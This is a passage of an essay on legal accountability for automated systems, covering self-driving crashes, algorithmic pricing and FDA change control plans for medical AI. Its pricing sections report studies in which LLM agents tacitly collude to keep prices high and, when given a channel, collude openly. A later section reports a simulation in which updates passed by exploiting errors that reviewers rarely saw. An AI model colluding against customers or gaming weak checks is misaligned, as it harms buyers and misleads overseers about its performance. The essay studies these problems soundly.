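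Vasquez was the only person the state prosecuted over the crash. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The offence was an undesignated felony, meaning a court could reduce it to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

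In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this kind of outcome. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system. On his blog Memex, the Observer columnist John Naughton applies the term to the Uber safety driver, the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France plane.

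The term fits the legal outcome better than it fits Vasquez's conduct. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez or anyone else to respond instantly when the car had detected a pedestrian but had neither stopped nor alerted her. This would be a strong defence if she had been watching the road and the software had surprised her. But on the NTSB's figures she did not need to respond instantly, and she was breaking a rule she knew about. She fairly bore some of the blame because she had enough control to prevent this death.

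However, Uber's managers and engineers, not Vasquez, decided to switch off Volvo's automatic braking, remove the second person and leave the recordings unwatched, and no criminal court examined those choices. Polk's decision may still have been legally correct, because a mental element is hard to prove when many people in a company each contributed a little to the danger. Proving that one driver was looking at her phone is much easier. A moral crumple zone can therefore form even around a person who did something wrong, because her fault is easier to prove than the company's.

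### A jury divides the fault

Civil courts can divide responsibility between a driver and a company, as a Miami jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

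Autopilot only assists the driver, who must supervise it at all times, so McGee was legally in charge of the car. Benavides's family and Angulo still sued Tesla under product liability law, which claimants now also use against chatbot makers. They argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust it too much. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*, their lawyer told the jury that even the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people.

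In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

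Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, arguing in part that the jury should not have heard public statements about Autopilot by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business association that filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, lists the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, their fallback request is to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would reduce the total to about $170 million.

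The Chamber's main objection is that the verdict expands product liability by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. It would be unfair to punish a company for leaving out a safety feature that nobody had thought it needed, but this danger was already well known. In 2017, two years before McGee dropped his phone, the NTSB recommended that six makers of cars with this kind of driver assistance find better ways to detect when drivers were not paying attention and to alert them. The recommendation followed a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016. It was not law, and it does not prove that Tesla's design was defective, but it makes it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of accident.

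Vasquez and McGee were both distracted by their phones while software helped them drive or drove for them. Their cases seem to have ended differently mainly because of the type of proceeding. The Florida jury could divide responsibility between the driver and the company in proportions it chose, and Tesla could afford to pay (condition 4).

The weakness is how long the case has taken (condition 6). More than seven years after the crash, the courts have still not settled what Tesla owes, and Tesla has changed its technology a great deal since 2019. If the verdict stands, it may influence how carmakers design and advertise driver assistance, but it came too late to influence the cars they sold between the crash and the verdict.

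### A responsible company named in advance

Britain has tried to set a safety standard for self-driving cars before anyone is hurt. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car counts as self-driving only if the government checks that it passes a self-driving test and authorises it. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the principles behind the test must be designed to ensure that cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The authorisation must also specify which features pass the test and where and when people may use them.

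Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, which may be its manufacturer or the developer of its software. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, this company takes general responsibility for making sure that the car continues to pass the test. It has to accept that responsibility if it wants to sell the car. Because the duty concerns how well the car drives, the company should find it hard to escape by arguing that nobody could have predicted what the software would do.

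The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also protects the "user-in-charge", the person in the driving seat who is in a position to take control of the car while an authorised feature is driving it. Under section 47, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven, subject to some exceptions. A car without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator instead.

This would prevent the most obvious kind of moral crumple zone, but it would not have helped Vasquez or McGee. Uber's experimental car needed constant supervision, as Autopilot does, so neither would have qualified as an authorised self-driving car, and the person at the wheel would still legally have been the driver. In Tempe, a requirement to submit a safety plan before testing would have been more useful. For driver assistance, the most relevant part of the Act may be its new offences against marketing such systems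 as self-driving, which address the complaint the jury heard about the name "Autopilot".

The scheme has not yet been tested. Carrilho reported on the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026 that full implementation still depended on secondary legislation and that the government was aiming for 2027.

### Traffic violations without a driver

When a driverless car made an illegal turn in California, the police had no driver to ticket. According to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, such violations had been going unpunished.

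Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California who see an apparent violation have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer of the driving technology. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says in *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming. The DMV, which issues the permits these companies need, investigates each notice and decides what the company must fix. If the company cannot fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

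This makes sense for software. A fine is meant to correct one driver's behaviour, but a fault in a driverless car may be present in every car running the same program, and only the company can correct it. The notices also give the DMV information it would otherwise have to get from the companies. But they cover only what an officer sees, and a pattern of small violations may reveal little about a rare and fatal fault.

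California has therefore also strengthened its checks before deployment. A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to operate commercially, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles at each stage, and heavy ones 500,000. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe. These requirements are much closer to what the NTSB wanted from Arizona.

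### Unpredictable software or human choices

Matthias's argument applies best to the way Uber's software kept reclassifying Herzberg. Nobody at the company could have predicted that sequence of mistakes. But it led to her death because of decisions people had made and could have changed: to discard an object's history whenever its classification changed, to delay hard braking for a second and to switch off Volvo's system. After the crash, Uber reversed all three decisions and programmed the software to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided Herzberg.

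Bruce Landsberg, then vice chairman of the NTSB, wrote in a statement attached to its report that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place". Hilbert makes the same distinction between foreseeing a kind of failure and foreseeing each instance of it. The kind of failure was also foreseeable in Key Largo, where the driver's inattention mattered more than any surprising behaviour by the car.

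In both cases, the gap came mainly from choices about whom to hold responsible. Arizona chose not to review Uber's tests, and its prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. In Florida, a jury that could consider the conduct of both the driver and the company found both responsible.

These were fairly crude failures, however, and investigators could explain them. As developers fix the known problems, a larger share of the remaining crashes may have causes that nobody anticipated, and victims will find it harder to prove that a company should have foreseen them. The British approach would then have an advantage over a negligence claim, because it names the responsible company before anyone knows what will go wrong.

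## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The deaths in Tempe and Key Largo followed from people's careless choices, which investigators could trace. Pricing software can do harm without any such choice. Two shops may each buy a program, tell it to maximise profit and leave it running, and the programs may learn to keep prices high even though neither shop asked for this or contacted the other. Customers then pay more than they would in a competitive market, and the shops have probably done nothing unlawful.

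### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition and "concerted practices", a looser category that includes competitors telling one another what they plan to charge. Both provisions require some contact or understanding between firms.

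Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If the owners meet and agree to charge €1.80 a litre, they have formed a cartel. But if each owner notices that the other matches every price cut within the hour, both may stop cutting. The price could then settle at €1.80 without an agreement, and generally neither owner has broken the law. Economists call this tacit collusion.

The law tolerates tacit collusion for practical reasons. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) explains that authorities look for communication because it is hard to be certain that collusion caused a high price, and because they cannot observe the rules people have in mind when they coordinate. Remedies are also difficult, since a judge can order competitors to stop meeting but can hardly order a shop to ignore its competitors' prices. Most experts also thought people would seldom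 manage tacit collusion, so tolerating it seemed to do little harm.

The requirement of an agreement therefore identifies the conduct that deserves punishment, much as the mental element does in crimes such as hacking. But software may cause the same harm without an agreement.

### Two programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table that scores each possible price in each situation by the profit expected to follow. The program usually charges the price with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random, and after each round it updates the score of the price it just charged.

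Two such programs, each selling a slightly different product, set prices at the same time, received the results and set prices again. They could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous round. They could not send messages, and nobody gave them information about the market or instructions to cooperate.

To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues compared the programs' profit with two benchmarks. Competitive profit is what each firm earns when it sets its best price for today, given its competitor's price, and ignores tomorrow. Monopoly profit is what each would earn if a single owner set both prices. The measure is:

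profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose each shop would earn $100 a day under competition and $200 under a single owner. If the programs earn each shop $170, they have gained $70 of a possible $100, so the profit gain is 70%. A gain of 0% means ordinary competition and 100% means a perfect cartel.

The programs achieved gains of 70% to 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the gain was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

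High profits alone would not prove collusion, since badly trained programs might set high prices by mistake. Calvano and colleagues therefore removed the conditions that collusion needs. The gain fell to 16% when the programs gave much less weight to future profit. It was also small when the programs had no memory of past prices and so could not respond to a price cut.

They also forced one trained program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and then both returned to the old price, usually within five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the second program responded to a cut of almost any size by dropping to about 1.54. Economists call this response punishment, which describes its effect rather than a motive. It made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and lowered the total profit of the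 program that made the cut by 3% to 4% on average.

For an investigator looking for a cartel, the programs leave "no trace whatever of concerted action", as Calvano and colleagues put it.

The programs learn very slowly, which is the obvious objection to these results. With mid-range settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to reach stable behaviour, which would take roughly eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Profits began to rise well before that, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new competitors, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to the old level. Most of what a program learns about colluding is therefore specific to one competitor, so training in a simulation would only partly help a real shop.

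### Language models as pricing agents

Large language models mostly remove this objection, because their developers have already trained them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents based on GPT-4 in nearly the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for itself to read in the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the competitor also being a program.

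Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, 21 times each. One told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other said that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but the first version led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. By the measure above, the second produced a gain of about 55%. A merchant could easily write either version without thinking about competition law.

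The agents' notes suggest part of the reason. Agents given the first set of instructions wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge, while a sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount.

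This is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may not drive its behaviour. However, the effect is small and the replacement also erased the agent's other notes, so fear of price wars probably explains only part of the high prices.

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. The profit gain works out at about 43%. Some collusion remained, but it was well below GPT-4's level with the same instructions, so collusion does not simply increase with capability.

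*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports experiments in which agents that sold several goods divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which Andon Labs gave models ways to communicate, which the models used to collude. Competition lawyers might find that case easier, because the messages would at least be evidence of contact between the agents.

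A cautious merchant might not discover the problem in advance. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. All the merchants in a market could therefore overcharge while acting in good faith.

This gap differs somewhat from the one Matthias described. It exists because the merchant has broken no legal duty. The merchant is easy to identify, can pay damages and can switch the program off. Since researchers have published these results, the merchant could arguably also foresee the harm.

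### From simulations to petrol stations

All these markets were simple, and some complications make collusion harder. When Calvano and colleagues had a competitor enter and leave the market at random, the profit gain fell below 60%, and undercutting became profitable in a sizeable share of cases. They did not test firms whose costs change in ways competitors cannot see, where a program might respond to a price cut that only reflects lower costs as if it were an attempt to take customers.

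When Fish and colleagues gave the two agents different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the one that charged less earned more. A firm that noticed this would have a reason to choose the instructions that led to lower prices. It is still unclear how easily such collusion breaks down, and *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a separate paper on its fragility.

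The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where software that learns to set petrol prices became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how the software affected stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it.

Stations did not announce that they had adopted the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly from the summer of 2017.

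Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for example because they already expect higher profits. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of adoption from the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it, which they used as a stand-in for encouragement from the brand's headquarters.

According to Clark and Ershov, two of the study's four authors, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor, which is hard to explain if the software merely predicted demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. After adoption, these stations became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

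A 40% rise in margins raises prices by much less than 40%. If a station made 10 cents on a litre that sold for €1.50 (invented figures), it would now make 14 cents, and drivers would pay less than 3% more. That still adds up to a lot of money across a whole country.

The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier working paper by Assad and the same co-authors put the average increase at 9%, and at 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing software. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted it, and could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If they did, a common supplier might have coordinated their prices, which would be a different problem from independent learning. Clark and Ershov add that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies involved. So the study is good evidence that pricing software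 weakened competition, but only suggestive evidence that programs learned to collude on their own.

### RealPage and the new state laws

American prosecutors have had more success where competitors used the same service. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords each day. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that competing landlords had agreed to give it confidential information about their rents and leases, and that its software used this information to advise all of them.

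This case is much closer to traditional price-fixing than the pricing experiments are, though people often discuss them together. The landlords had signed contracts with a company that knew what their competitors were charging. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors who never meet can coordinate through a shared partner. Prosecutors could point to people who had decided to share the data and a company that had decided how to use it.

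Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage agreed in November 2025 to settle without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the company's software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and any such data used to train it must be at least 12 months old. The software may not model local effects in any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices. The Department of Justice adds that the company may not survey landlords for confidential data or help them discuss pricing strategies.

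A judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). Two landlords in the same case, Greystar and LivCor, also settled.

Critics think the settlement is too weak. One critic, Hepner, told Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data is still price-fixing. That is true if competitors have agreed to do it. But a landlord's own program that learns from advertised rents involves no confidential data and no agreement, and the settlement does not cover it.

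Two states passed broader laws in October 2025. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It covers a "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data, confidential or not, to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing somebody into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

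Two shops that consult the same language model about each other's prices might be using a common pricing algorithm under this definition. But without a conspiracy or coercion, they would not have broken the law. If each shop had developed its own program, the definition would probably not apply.

New York's law covers only residential rents, but it relies less on proof of an agreement. It forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting information such as rents from two or more landlords, analysing it and recommending terms. The law clearly covers services like RealPage's. It might also cover a landlord's own program if courts decide that copying competitors' advertised rents counts as collecting information from them, but that is far from certain.

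So the settlement and AB 325 would not cover programs that learn independently, and New York's law might cover them only for rented homes. None of the three would help drivers in a German town where every petrol station had bought its own pricing software.

### Testing the program instead

Calvano and colleagues suggest instead that an agency or court that suspects collusion could demand the pricing program and test it in a simulation of the industry concerned. It would judge the program by what it does, regardless of what its owner intended. Investigators could repeat the test as often as they like to see how the program responds to a price cut, which they can't do with a human manager.

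Clark and Ershov describe a test that regulators could use before any harm occurs. The tester would have a simulated competitor cut its price and see how the pricing program responds. The program would fail if its response was designed to push prices back up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* also cites a proposal to require certification before AI agents may make market decisions.

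An auditor could also examine the prices a program has charged. Fish and colleagues mention early research on this by Hartline, Long and Zhang, among others. Roughly, the auditor checks whether the seller could have earned more by charging a different price, given what its competitors charged at the time. A program that keeps its price high only to avoid retaliation should often fail this test, because on most days it could have earned more by undercutting its competitors.

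An audit would avoid the need to prove an agreement, but it depends heavily on an informed authority (condition 5). Four difficulties seem serious:

- Matching a competitor's price cut is also what a fiercely competitive shop does. The tester has to look at what happens afterwards, and needs a good estimate of the competitive price.
- The re-pairing experiment suggests that a program may collude with the competitor it learned alongside and hardly at all with a stranger. Testing it alone could miss the problem, so the authority may need the programs of several firms.
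- Clark and Ershov say that an algorithm's pricing rules are written in its code. This is true of simple programs, but nobody can read a language model's pricing rule from its weights.
- A small change in instructions can alter a language model's prices considerably. An audit would have to cover the instructions as well as the model, and a firm could change them the next day.

Firms could do some of this testing themselves. Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in 2026 remarks quoted by Fish and colleagues that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Prosecutors can enforce that principle against a firm when its software helps carry out an agreement. The warning has less force without an agreement, because independently buying and using such software does not break competition law in most countries.

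A failed audit would therefore need to have legal consequences, which it mostly doesn't today. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of harm emerged, companies that had already broken competition law could be required to prove that their algorithms played no part. That would help in cases like RealPage's, but not where independent programs have kept prices high and nobody has broken the law. In those cases, legislators would have to forbid the pricing behaviour itself, or at least let a regulator order a firm to replace a program that fails its audit.

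## Medical software that changes after approval

The owner of a pricing program may change it the day after an authority tests it. Medical regulators have faced a similar problem for years. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a program that reads scans or heart recordings, it certifies the version it reviewed. If the company later retrains the program on data from new patients, it has in effect made a different product, which may be better or worse than the one the FDA examined.

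The FDA's predetermined change control plan lets a company get permission for future software changes before it makes them. It is the most developed attempt so far to regulate software that keeps learning.

### Why a fixed model gets worse

The simplest solution is to forbid changes. For years the FDA typically authorised only "locked" software, which always gives the same result for the same input.

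Even a locked program, which does not change after approval, can become less accurate as the images it analyses change. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, describe how medical images change over time as hospitals buy new scanners, treat different patients and see diseases in new forms. Radiologists can adjust to this, but even slight differences in an image can cause a trained model to make errors.

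It is less clear how much harm drift has done so far. González and colleagues say that models deteriorate until they are no longer reliable, but also that many medical AI products are too new to have shown a critical decline.

Retraining on recent data is the obvious remedy, but until recently it required a new approval in both the United States and the European Union, which was slow and expensive, especially for small companies. In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies assess medical devices, and in July 2023 only seven of the 35 that one website tracked were offering audits within a year. González and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wu and others, which found reports of updates with new data for only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices. Some companies may have updated their devices without reporting it. But if the figure is roughly right, a rule meant to prevent unsafe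 changes was also keeping outdated models on the market.

### From locked software to planned changes

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed a way out. A company would describe the changes it expected to make, and the method it would use to make them safely, when it first applied to sell the device. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, give the original names of these two parts as "SaMD Prespecifications" and the "Algorithm Change Protocol". (SaMD stands for software as a medical device.)

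In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a company no longer needs a new authorisation for a significant change to a device if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has already authorised. The FDA may require the company to give notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency drafted in April 2023, completed in December 2024 and issued again in August 2025. Baumhardt (2025) writes in *Small Change* that the most noteworthy revision to the draft extended the title from machine learning to AI in general. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new submission. The guidance, unlike the statute,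 isn't binding.

The final guidance came more than five and a half years after the discussion paper, a clear case of the pacing problem. Once a company has an authorised plan, however, it can release each planned update as soon as the update passes its tests. The plan therefore eases the shortage of time (condition 6), but only by requiring more foresight (condition 1).

### The three parts of a plan

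The first part describes the modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. Suitable changes include:

- retraining to improve performance on the same kind of data
- accepting data from another make of scanner
- adapting the device to a particular group within the patients it already serves, once the company has enough data about them.

The company must also say how often it expects to make changes, and whether every customer will receive the same version or each hospital will get its own. It has to state whether people will make the changes or the software will make them automatically. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, and suggests that companies limit how far these can go.

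The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the company will manage its data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, and it sets the scores that a new version must reach. The FDA says the test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. Otherwise a model could score well by picking up the peculiarities of one hospital.

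The third part, the impact assessment, describes the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks. For example, retraining on data from a large city hospital might improve average accuracy but make the device worse for rural patients. The assessment should identify that risk, and the protocol should include a test for it.

With a plan, the company still produces the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but keeps it in its own files. The FDA does not intend to re-examine these changes when the company next submits an application. It therefore depends heavily on the company's quality system, its internal procedures for designing, testing and documenting products. If a device needs full premarket approval, the FDA must reject the plan if it finds that the company's procedures break FDA rules. If a device qualifies by being substantially equivalent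 to one already on the market, the FDA can refuse on these grounds only if the failure poses a potentially serious risk to health.

A competitor that claims its device is equivalent must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not one changed later under the plan. This rule limits the damage from a bad update. Without it, a change the FDA had never examined could become the standard for other companies' products.

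### A heart-rhythm detector retrained each quarter

Suppose a company sells a wearable patch that adults use at home to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The company's plan allows it to retrain the detector every three months on new recordings from the same patch. Before each release, it tests the new version on 2,000 recordings with atrial fibrillation and 8,000 without. The device, the acceptance limits and the results below are invented.

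Sensitivity is the share of recordings with atrial fibrillation that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of recordings without it that the detector does not flag.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity in patients over 80 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in the plan | At least 95% | At least 97% | At least 92% | |
| March update | 96.2% | 97.5% | 94% | The company may release it |
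| June update | 96.8% | 98.1% | 88% | The company must reject it |

The March update meets every limit. The company records the results, updates the labelling and releases the new version without asking the FDA.

The June update looks better overall, missing 64 of the 2,000 recordings with atrial fibrillation, compared with 76 in March. But among the 200 recordings from patients over 80, it misses 24, up from 12. A plan that set limits only on average performance would have allowed this update.

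The company can keep selling the March version while it tries again, since the FDA doesn't treat skipping a planned change as a breach. If the company released the June update anyway, or lowered the limit to 85% without permission, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded". The FDA could then seek to have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

In September the company trains a version that warns hospital staff of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can kill within minutes. This version needs a new submission even if it passes every test with a score of 99%, because a plan cannot change a device's intended use. The FDA agreed to a patch that tells people at home to see a doctor, and has not considered what happens when a nurse relies on it to sound an alarm.

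The boundary is not always this clear. In a separate draft on plans for medical devices generally, the FDA used a change involving arrhythmia alarms in hospitals as an example of what did not belong in a plan. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* objects that the change, as described, did not seem likely to introduce a new risk. The FDA encourages companies to discuss a plan with it before they apply, which helps but takes time.

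### How a bad update can pass

A plan for changing the software needs good tests, because retraining can be unpredictable. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained language models to detect false answers. They repeated each training setup 59 times, changing only the random seed, which affects such things as the order of the training examples. With one setup, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several did little better than guessing.

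These were not medical devices, and a heart-rhythm detector might be much more stable. The result still supports the FDA's approach of testing every new version, because a method that worked once may not work again. It is more worrying for plans that give each hospital its own version. If a company retrains a model separately for 200 hospitals and one run in 20 fails, it should expect about ten failed models, and it has to catch all of them.

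A company whose update fails a test can change the training slightly and try again until a version passes. If it uses the same test recordings each time, the version that passes may do better on those recordings but no better on new patients. A good protocol would therefore limit how often the company can reuse its test data.

The choice of errors to count matters even more. Users of the patch will complain about false alarms, but if it misses an irregular rhythm, probably nobody will know until the patient has a stroke. A company that relied on complaints could make its detector less sensitive and believe the detector had improved.

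*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) shows this effect in a simulation of financial screening. The program flagged suspicious cases, and analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of those it cleared. When the simulation accepted any change that reduced the visible errors, it accepted 309 harmful changes. In 49 of 90 runs, the program ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

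Akhtyamov then required each change to pass a preset test on past cases whose correct answers were known. Of 7,449 proposed changes, 144 passed, and none of those increased errors on cases held back from the test. However, in the hardest version of the simulation, the test blocked the correct repair in half the runs. The data were artificial and the changes came from a simple search program, so the figures are weak evidence about medicine. But the failure occurred because some errors are much easier to see than others, and that applies equally to the patch.

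### What regulators learn after sale

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices contained 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The total does not show how many devices have a change control plan. The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe its plan, so outsiders should be able to count the plans, but a count would not show how often companies used them or how the updates performed.

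There is also little evidence about how well the devices work once they are on sale. According to a review cited by IntuitionLabs, manufacturers had recalled about 40 of 691 devices (5.8%), mostly because of software problems. That figure may understate the number of faulty devices, since a recall happens only after somebody has noticed a fault. Slow drift is easy to miss because each wrong result looks like an ordinary mistake.

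The plan could help here because the protocol should include monitoring in real use, though the FDA asks for this only "as applicable". González and colleagues find that neither the FDA's plan nor the EU's AI Act clearly defines a deterioration in performance. They think the manufacturer should define this before approval and decide in advance what to do if an update helps some patients and harms others. For the patch, the company might promise to have cardiologists check 500 random recordings a month, including ones the detector had passed as normal, and to tell the FDA if sensitivity fell below 95%.

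*FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* argues that repeated local monitoring after sale should be central to the development of health AI. This seems right, because a device can work well in the hospitals that tested it and badly in one with older equipment. But somebody has to pay for the checks, and a small hospital may have neither the staff nor enough patients to detect a modest decline in performance.

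The plan therefore solves much of the problem of foreseen change. Companies can lawfully replace an ageing model, and they must commit to a standard before they know whether the new version will meet it. The plan does much less about harm that develops between updates, because the authority is well informed (condition 5) when it approves the plan but may learn little afterwards.

### When a changed system becomes a new one

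The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach, though lawmakers have postponed its duties for high-risk systems. These systems include many medical devices, and each must pass a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

Under Article 3(23), a change made after sale is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at that assessment. So the March update to the patch would probably need no new assessment in Europe either, if the company had documented it properly, while the hospital alarm would need one.

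*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) argues that these rules contain a theory of identity, because a regulator who decides whether a change is substantial is deciding whether the system is still the one that was approved. His example is a program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. Hospital engineers make further changes of their own. Its accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians think it is a new one and want a full reassessment.

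On Ferrario's account, a system remains the same only if three things do:

1. its function, such as sorting patients by urgency
2. its trustworthiness profile, meaning the requirements it must meet in that setting, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability
3. its trustworthiness level, meaning how well it meets them overall.

The new fairness constraints and explanations alter the second, so the clinicians are right unless the provider had planned for the changes.

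This is more useful than asking whether the code has changed, which happens with every update. But the third condition is too strict if a regulator applies it literally. An update that made the patch more accurate would change its level, and a company should not need a new assessment for every improvement. Acceptable ranges, like the limits in a change control plan, would work better.

Ferrario also asks when two copies count as the same system at a given time, and finds that the Act provides no test of its own. His imaginary provider has sold the triage program to twelve institutions. If each retrains its copy on local patients, good results at one may be weak evidence of how the program performs at the others. The same question arises under the FDA's plans when they allow local versions.

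An update can also cause problems when it is clearly permitted. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for when users cannot tell why the same input now produces a different result. A cardiologist who has learned to ignore the patch's alarms during exercise may go on ignoring them after an update has made them reliable. Telling doctors about every change would overwhelm them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose disclosing changes that pass a threshold of importance. The FDA recommends that labelling describe the changes a company has made, which is a start, but a busy doctor may never read the label.

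### Agents that change without an update

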